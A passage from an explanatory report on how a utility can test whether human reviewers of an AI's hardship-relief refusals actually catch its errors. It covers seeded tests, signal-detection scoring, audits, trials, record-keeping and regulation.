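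The reviewer helped cause the error, but she had reported the lack of time, and her log shows she was working through the queue as fast as she could. She gets a reminder about averaging and no penalty. If the log had shown 20 free minutes and no documents opened, she would bear more responsibility. The head of customer support has to explain to the panel of applicants why she relied on a warning. The chief operating officer has the most to explain, because she knew about the shortage and could have ended it, and the board cuts her bonus. The provider disclosed the fault but missed its deadline, so it pays for the recheck.

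The auditor's sample of 210 refusals in a normal month should contain seven or eight with the payslip fault if reviewers have missed them all, and fewer if they have caught some. If her December report didn't mention any, the board should also ask her whether the sample happened to contain none or she hadn't looked at the earlier payslips.

If the AI had given this household a very low score, the company would have sent the refusal without a reviewer seeing it. No reviewer would then be to blame, but the head of customer support chose which refusals people check, and the chief operating officer approved the system on those terms. Both managers would owe the shift worker the same explanation, and the company would owe him the same money.

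## Testing whether oversight works

The file on the shift worker's refusal in January records the reviewer's name, the time and the decision, but not how much of the file the reviewer read. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to keep humans in control while weakening the control they have. It recommends checking the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate problems, and whether they were able to change outcomes.

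### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. Suppose that 600 of the 4,200 refusals recommended in one month are wrong, and that the hardship team reviews all 4,200 and overrides 420, or 10%. Three very different teams could have that same override rate.

| Team | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals changed | Overrides | Errors left |
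|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% catch rate, 5% false override rate | 240 | 180 | 420 | 540 |
| 70% catch rate, no false overrides | 420 | 0 | 420 | 180 |
| Overrides one case in ten at random | 60 | 360 | 420 | 900 |

The second team removes most of the AI's errors, while the third adds 300 more. A target for overrides would make things worse, because the quickest way to meet it is to behave like the third team.

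An override rate of zero is more informative than other rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that builds and tests software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing its work. To interpret any other rate, the company has to find out which recommendations were wrong.

### Running a seeded test

In a seeded test, the organisation places recommendations it knows are wrong among real ones and counts how many the reviewers correct. Airports have long done this with software called threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to 1–4% of the bags on a screener's display. When the screener reports a suspicious item, the software immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection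 data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport.

The utility would start by choosing realistic errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI's judgement in science, starts with an independently established answer and introduces one known error. The company's auditor could take a closed application from a household that definitely qualified, change the names and account number, and attach a refusal based on one plausible fault. The faults should occur in the same proportions as in real work. The payslip fault causes 150 of the 600 wrong refusals each month, so 12 or 13 of 50 planted cases should contain it.

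She also needs closed applications that the AI was right to refuse, including some where the refusal looks wrong at first glance. If she adds 200 of these and spreads all 250 planted cases over a month, the share of wrong recommendations in the queue rises only from 14.3% to 14.6%, so the test shouldn't make reviewers unusually suspicious.

Planted cases must not affect real applicants. A hidden code should block letters, payments and debt collection, and keep the cases out of the budget figures and any data used to train the AI. The phone number on a planted application should reach a colleague with a script, so that the company can also test whether reviewers find facts that appear in no document, such as the two unlisted grandchildren. At ten minutes each, 250 cases take about 42 hours of reviewers' time, so the company should include this in their workload and avoid testing during a January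 backlog.

To score the test, the auditor needs both the catch rate and the false override rate. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that counting only the errors people catch rewards suspicion, since somebody who overrides everything catches them all. It combines the two rates using signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, also apply to oversight. If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false override rate, the reviewers' sensitivity is

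*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*c*) − Φ⁻¹(*f*),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For rates of 40% and 5%, *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.4. Overriding at random gives zero. If either rate is exactly 0% or 100%, the formula gives infinity, so testers add half a case to the count and one to the total.

This measure separates the ability to recognise errors from the willingness to override. Suppose a manager tells the team to be more suspicious, and the team's sensitivity stays at 1.4. It might then overturn 60% of wrong refusals and 13% of right ones. Over 4,200 refusals, the reviewers would fix 360 errors and create about 460, so the total number of errors would rise. But because the company counts one wrong refusal as equal to three wrong grants, the weighted gain would increase from 540 to about 620. Whether more suspicion improves the team's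 decisions therefore depends on the relative weight the company gives to each kind of error.

Finally, reviewers need to see what they missed. The protocol in *Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral conditions with an explicit request to audit. The utility could adapt this for its reviewers by giving them similar files in a training session and telling them to look for a fault. If they catch 80% of faults in training and 40% in ordinary work, they know how to find them, but something about the job stops them.

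### How many planted cases are enough

If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. Catching 80 of 200 gives an interval of 33% to 47%, and 320 of 800 gives 37% to 43%. Planting four times as many errors makes the interval about half as wide. The uncertainty is greater than these intervals show if a few reviewers or one type of error account for most of the misses, because the calculation assumes that the results are independent.

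The company needs only enough precision to make its decision. With a false override rate of 5%, the break-even formula requires a catch rate above 30% if both kinds of error count equally. Fifty cases are too few to tell whether reviewers meet that requirement, but 200 are enough. Under the company's 3:1 weighting, the required catch rate is only 10%, so 50 cases are enough. If reviewers change 10 of 200 right refusals, the actual false override rate could be as high as about 9%, but even then the required catch rate under this weighting would be 18%.

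Judging individual reviewers takes far more data. Fifty planted errors shared among six reviewers gives each about eight, and if a reviewer catches three of eight, the interval for their catch rate runs from 14% to 69%. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took an average of 125 tests per screener, 0.8 took 214 and 0.9 took 481. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. The numbers would differ for hardship reviews, but at eight planted errors a month, 214 tests would take more than two years. The company should use the results to judge the review process and coach reviewers, not to rank them.

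### Staff trust and recognisable tests

Airport screeners know that the software tests them. The utility should also tell reviewers in advance that it plants cases, what it records and who sees the scores, but not which cases are planted. A signed consent form means little when an employee can't easily refuse, so an agreement with staff representatives that limits how managers use the scores would offer better protection. Secret tests might measure normal behaviour more accurately for a few weeks, but once somebody recognised one, reviewers would have good reason to distrust the next request to report their own mistakes.

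Feedback may also make the work more satisfying. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI that marked student tests. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, and some felt bored or useless. They wanted a clearer role and designed screens that showed their progress. The researchers recommend also showing people what their interventions change. The utility could tell reviewers about real households they had helped as well as planted errors they had missed.

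Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 screeners images that an airport had used in such tests. In about one planted image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to detect. The overall effect was small, as the researchers estimate that without these clues the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Visible flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray than inside bags, where there was more clutter. An error planted in an application with very little in it, or a payslip in the wrong typeface, might stand out in the same way.

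Repeating test cases also makes scores harder to interpret. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over four years, but the data couldn't show whether screeners had become more skilled or had memorised the images. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did well on planted images were more likely to pass these tests, so the scores reflected real ability. But they passed only 79% of covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. The utility should treat its catch rate on seeded cases as probably optimistic, replace the cases regularly, and occasionally have a colleague submit a complete fictional application through the public website.

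### What audits, appeals and timings add

Seeded tests cover only the errors that somebody thought to plant. Audits of real cases can find others, and they can also show whether adding a reviewer reduces errors, without a full trial. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation leaves the decision unchanged, so any difference between the AI alone and the AI with a reviewer comes from the overrides. If an auditor checks all 420 overrides and finds that 240 corrected an error and 180 introduced one, the review has removed a net 60 errors, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. A sample of 100 overrides with 57 corrections would not be enough to show that review reduces errors.

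Audits of accepted cases are necessary to find the errors reviewers missed. If an auditor phones the households in 200 of the 3,780 accepted refusals and finds that 19 were wrong, this suggests that about 360 of the accepted refusals were wrong. Reviewers corrected another 240, so they caught about 240 of 600 wrong refusals, or 40%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between roughly 31% and 51%, which is about as precise as the test with 50 planted errors. The audit takes more work per case but covers errors that nobody anticipated.

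An independent second review is a cheaper check, provided the second reviewer sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements made independently improves accuracy. However, agreement doesn't prove that a judgement is right. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used one language model, GPT-4o, to sort questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics under eight different set-ups. All eight gave the same label to 191 of the 1,199 questions on which human coders had chosen another. The human coders may sometimes have been mistaken, but the set-ups' agreement couldn't show who was right, because they all used the same model. Two hardship reviewers with the same training can also miss the same things, so the second should have information the first lacked, for example from a phone call with the household.

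Appeals can reveal new kinds of fault, but only half of wrongly refused households appeal, and nobody appeals against a wrong grant. Review times are more useful for detecting bad reviews than for confirming good ones. If half of all reviews take under two minutes, the reviewers can't have read the documents in those cases, but a long review may only mean that somebody left the file open.

The company should also compare groups of applicants. Suppose 160 of the 600 wrong refusals concern disabled applicants, and reviewers correct 24 of these and 216 of the other 440. The overall catch rate is still 40%, but it is 15% for disabled applicants and 49% for everyone else. The auditor could test whether reviewers treat the groups differently by planting the same error in pairs of files that are identical except for the disability.

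These figures don't help unless the right cases reach the reviewers. If reviewers see only the 900 borderline refusals, which include half of the wrong ones, and catch 40% of the wrong refusals they see, they correct 20% of all wrong refusals. The routing can also change without anybody noticing. Yorke flagged any output with a confidence score below 0.99 in all eight set-ups. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%, although accuracy was always between 68% and 70%. Part of this variation came from how the software extracted the score, which for some set-ups may not have reflected confidence in the final answer. An organisation could easily make the same mistake, so it should test the routing again whenever somebody edits the AI's instructions.

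### Comparing the AI, the person and the pair

Audits can compare the AI's recommendations with the reviewed results, but they can't show how well people would decide without the AI. That requires a trial, in which the company could randomly assign some applications to reviewers who see the AI's recommendation and others to reviewers who don't. The AI can still make a recommendation for every application, so the company can score the AI alone without letting it decide anything. Somebody then has to thoroughly check a random sample from each group to establish the right answers.

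Suppose the results, scaled up to 10,000 applications, look like this:

| Who decides | Wrong refusals | Wrong grants | Total errors | Weighted 3:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Person alone | 450 | 750 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| AI, with a person reviewing refusals | 360 | 580 | 940 | 1,660 |

A person and the AI working together do best on both measures. The choice between people alone and the AI alone would depend on how heavily the company weights each kind of error, because people make more errors than the AI but fewer of the kind the company considers worse.

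### How effects change with use

A trial of human oversight in the first month of a system's use may not predict how well oversight works in the second year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research by Stevenson on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. People may come to trust a system too much, get tired of its warnings and ignore them, or gradually learn where it fails. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithm-assisted decision-making and found that only 51 dealt with this kind of change.

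They define four effects, which are easiest to see in an example. Suppose that, six months into a trial, reviewers who have never used the AI get 86% of decisions right, and those using it for the first time that day get 91%. Reviewers who have used it throughout get 88% if they still have access and 83% if they have just lost it.

- The immediate effect is +5 percentage points (91 − 86).
- The habituation effect, from getting used to the AI, is −3 (88 − 91).
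- The global effect, from using it throughout, is +2 (88 − 86), the sum of the first two.
- The skilling effect, on unaided work, is −3 (83 − 86).

A one-day trial would show a gain of five points, but the company would keep only two of them. When the immediate effect is positive and habituation is negative, Wang and Baiocchi suggest regular refresher training, or showing recommendations only where they help most. When the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, people need practice before they use the system on real cases. Wang and Baiocchi also recommend interviews, because the figures don't explain the behaviour.

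Switching the AI on and off at random from case to case can give misleading results, because a reviewer's unaided decisions may depend on the recommendations she saw earlier. Wang and Baiocchi would instead assign people to different schedules. Some always have the AI, some never do, and others start or stop at different times. Even with three periods there are six schedules, so the hardship team would have one reviewer on each and couldn't separate the effect of the schedule from differences between people. The team would have to join a larger trial with other utilities, and meanwhile repeat its seeded tests every few months to see whether the results are changing.

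### Records that let someone reconstruct a decision

Investigators can learn from a past decision only if they know what the reviewer saw and could do at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, Thokozile Phiri asks whether a hospital could show, six months after a clinician overrode an AI, what the clinician had seen. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replies that some facts exist only at the moment of decision, including what was on the screen and whether the person could still intervene. Investigators can't reconstruct these facts later unless the system saved them.

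The utility already logs each reviewer's first judgement, reasons, time spent and the documents she opened. It should also save everything else that was on her screen, the model version and instructions used for the recommendation, the cut-off at the time, and whether she could still change the result or the letter had already gone out.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends auditing these records for missing fields. The company should collect only the data it needs and delete it after a fixed period, because these files contain health and financial details and a detailed record of employees' work.

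The tests also need records. Yorke proposes a short assurance record for AI in public services. It would state the intended use and why errors matter, the model version and settings, which cases the test included and excluded, the results, what was not tested, the rule for human review, who is responsible, and what triggers further action. Excluding cases can make a system look more accurate. When Yorke dropped every question on which the eight set-ups disagreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. Records are also easy to lose. Yorke lost the raw outputs when the cloud environment that stored them was deleted. Yorke also had not fixed the model version, so a later comparison couldn't separate changes in the settings from changes over time.

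### Whether tests should be compulsory

While the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, recommended testing, for every high-risk use, whether human oversight can prevent harm. An article in The Parliament Magazine went further and called for compulsory randomised trials. It argued that if oversight couldn't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use the system in its current form. Article 14 as adopted doesn't require a trial to show that oversight works.

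Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* why these requirements are difficult to enforce. A checklist is cheap, but an auditor can tick "the overseer has been told about automation bias" without learning whether anyone catches errors. Experiments provide better evidence but need money and people trained in research methods. Results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after staff or software change. When the test measures fairness, there may be no agreed right answer to score against. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result.

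A further objection is that the tests may be unrealistic. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI at work is only beginning. A compulsory trial with volunteers and invented cases could become another certificate with little bearing on how a tired team works in January.

Yorke examined 37 official British and EU documents and found that both sets call for testing and oversight but leave many choices about measures and pass marks to organisations. One British framework recommends testing whether override mechanisms work and whether non-technical users can spot false or biased outputs. Yorke didn't study whether public bodies follow this guidance.

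There is a strong case for compulsory testing where a wrong decision can deprive somebody of their income or home, or damage their health, but requiring every small deployer to run a randomised trial would be excessive. It would make more sense for providers to run trials across several customers and for each deployer to run seeded tests and audits on its own staff. Regulators could require both to publish their results, including failures. The tests wouldn't be perfectly realistic, but they would provide much better evidence than a file of approvals.

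### Deciding what to do with the results

The company should write down its pass marks and the consequences of failure before it sees the results. Otherwise, Langer and colleagues warn, it can later justify almost any form of oversight as the best possible. The table assumes that the person who owns each decision has the power to carry it out.

| Result | Likely explanation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
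| Reviewers miss errors even when told to look for them | They don't know what the error looks like | Retrain them on those cases and test again |
| They find errors when told to look, but not in ordinary work | Time, targets or the screen get in the way | Redesign the review |
| They catch most errors they see, but audits find many in cases they never see | The routing sends them the wrong cases | Change which cases they review |
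| Their overrides do more weighted harm than good after retraining and redesign, and the AI alone meets the company's limits | Review adds errors | Automate those decisions, with audits and appeals |
| Every arrangement with the AI does worse than people alone, or one group still suffers far more errors | The system is unsuitable for this use | Withdraw it |

A single result near the pass mark is a reason to collect more data before acting, unless people are suffering serious harm in the meantime. The company should apply the rules separately to each type of decision. For example, it might automate grants if review creates more errors than it fixes, but keep human review for refusals. It can automate only where the law allows. If a review also gives the household a hearing, a low catch rate is a reason to improve the review while keeping the hearing.

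The company can realistically withdraw the system only if it has planned for this. Assessing 10,000 applications from the documents alone, at 15 minutes each, takes 2,500 hours a month, but the team of six has only 720. The company would need about 21 reviewers. Until it could hire them, it might grant temporary relief to everyone who applied and check the applications later. The head of customer support should agree the budget for this before the first test. Otherwise, the company will be tempted to pass the system because it can't afford to withdraw it.
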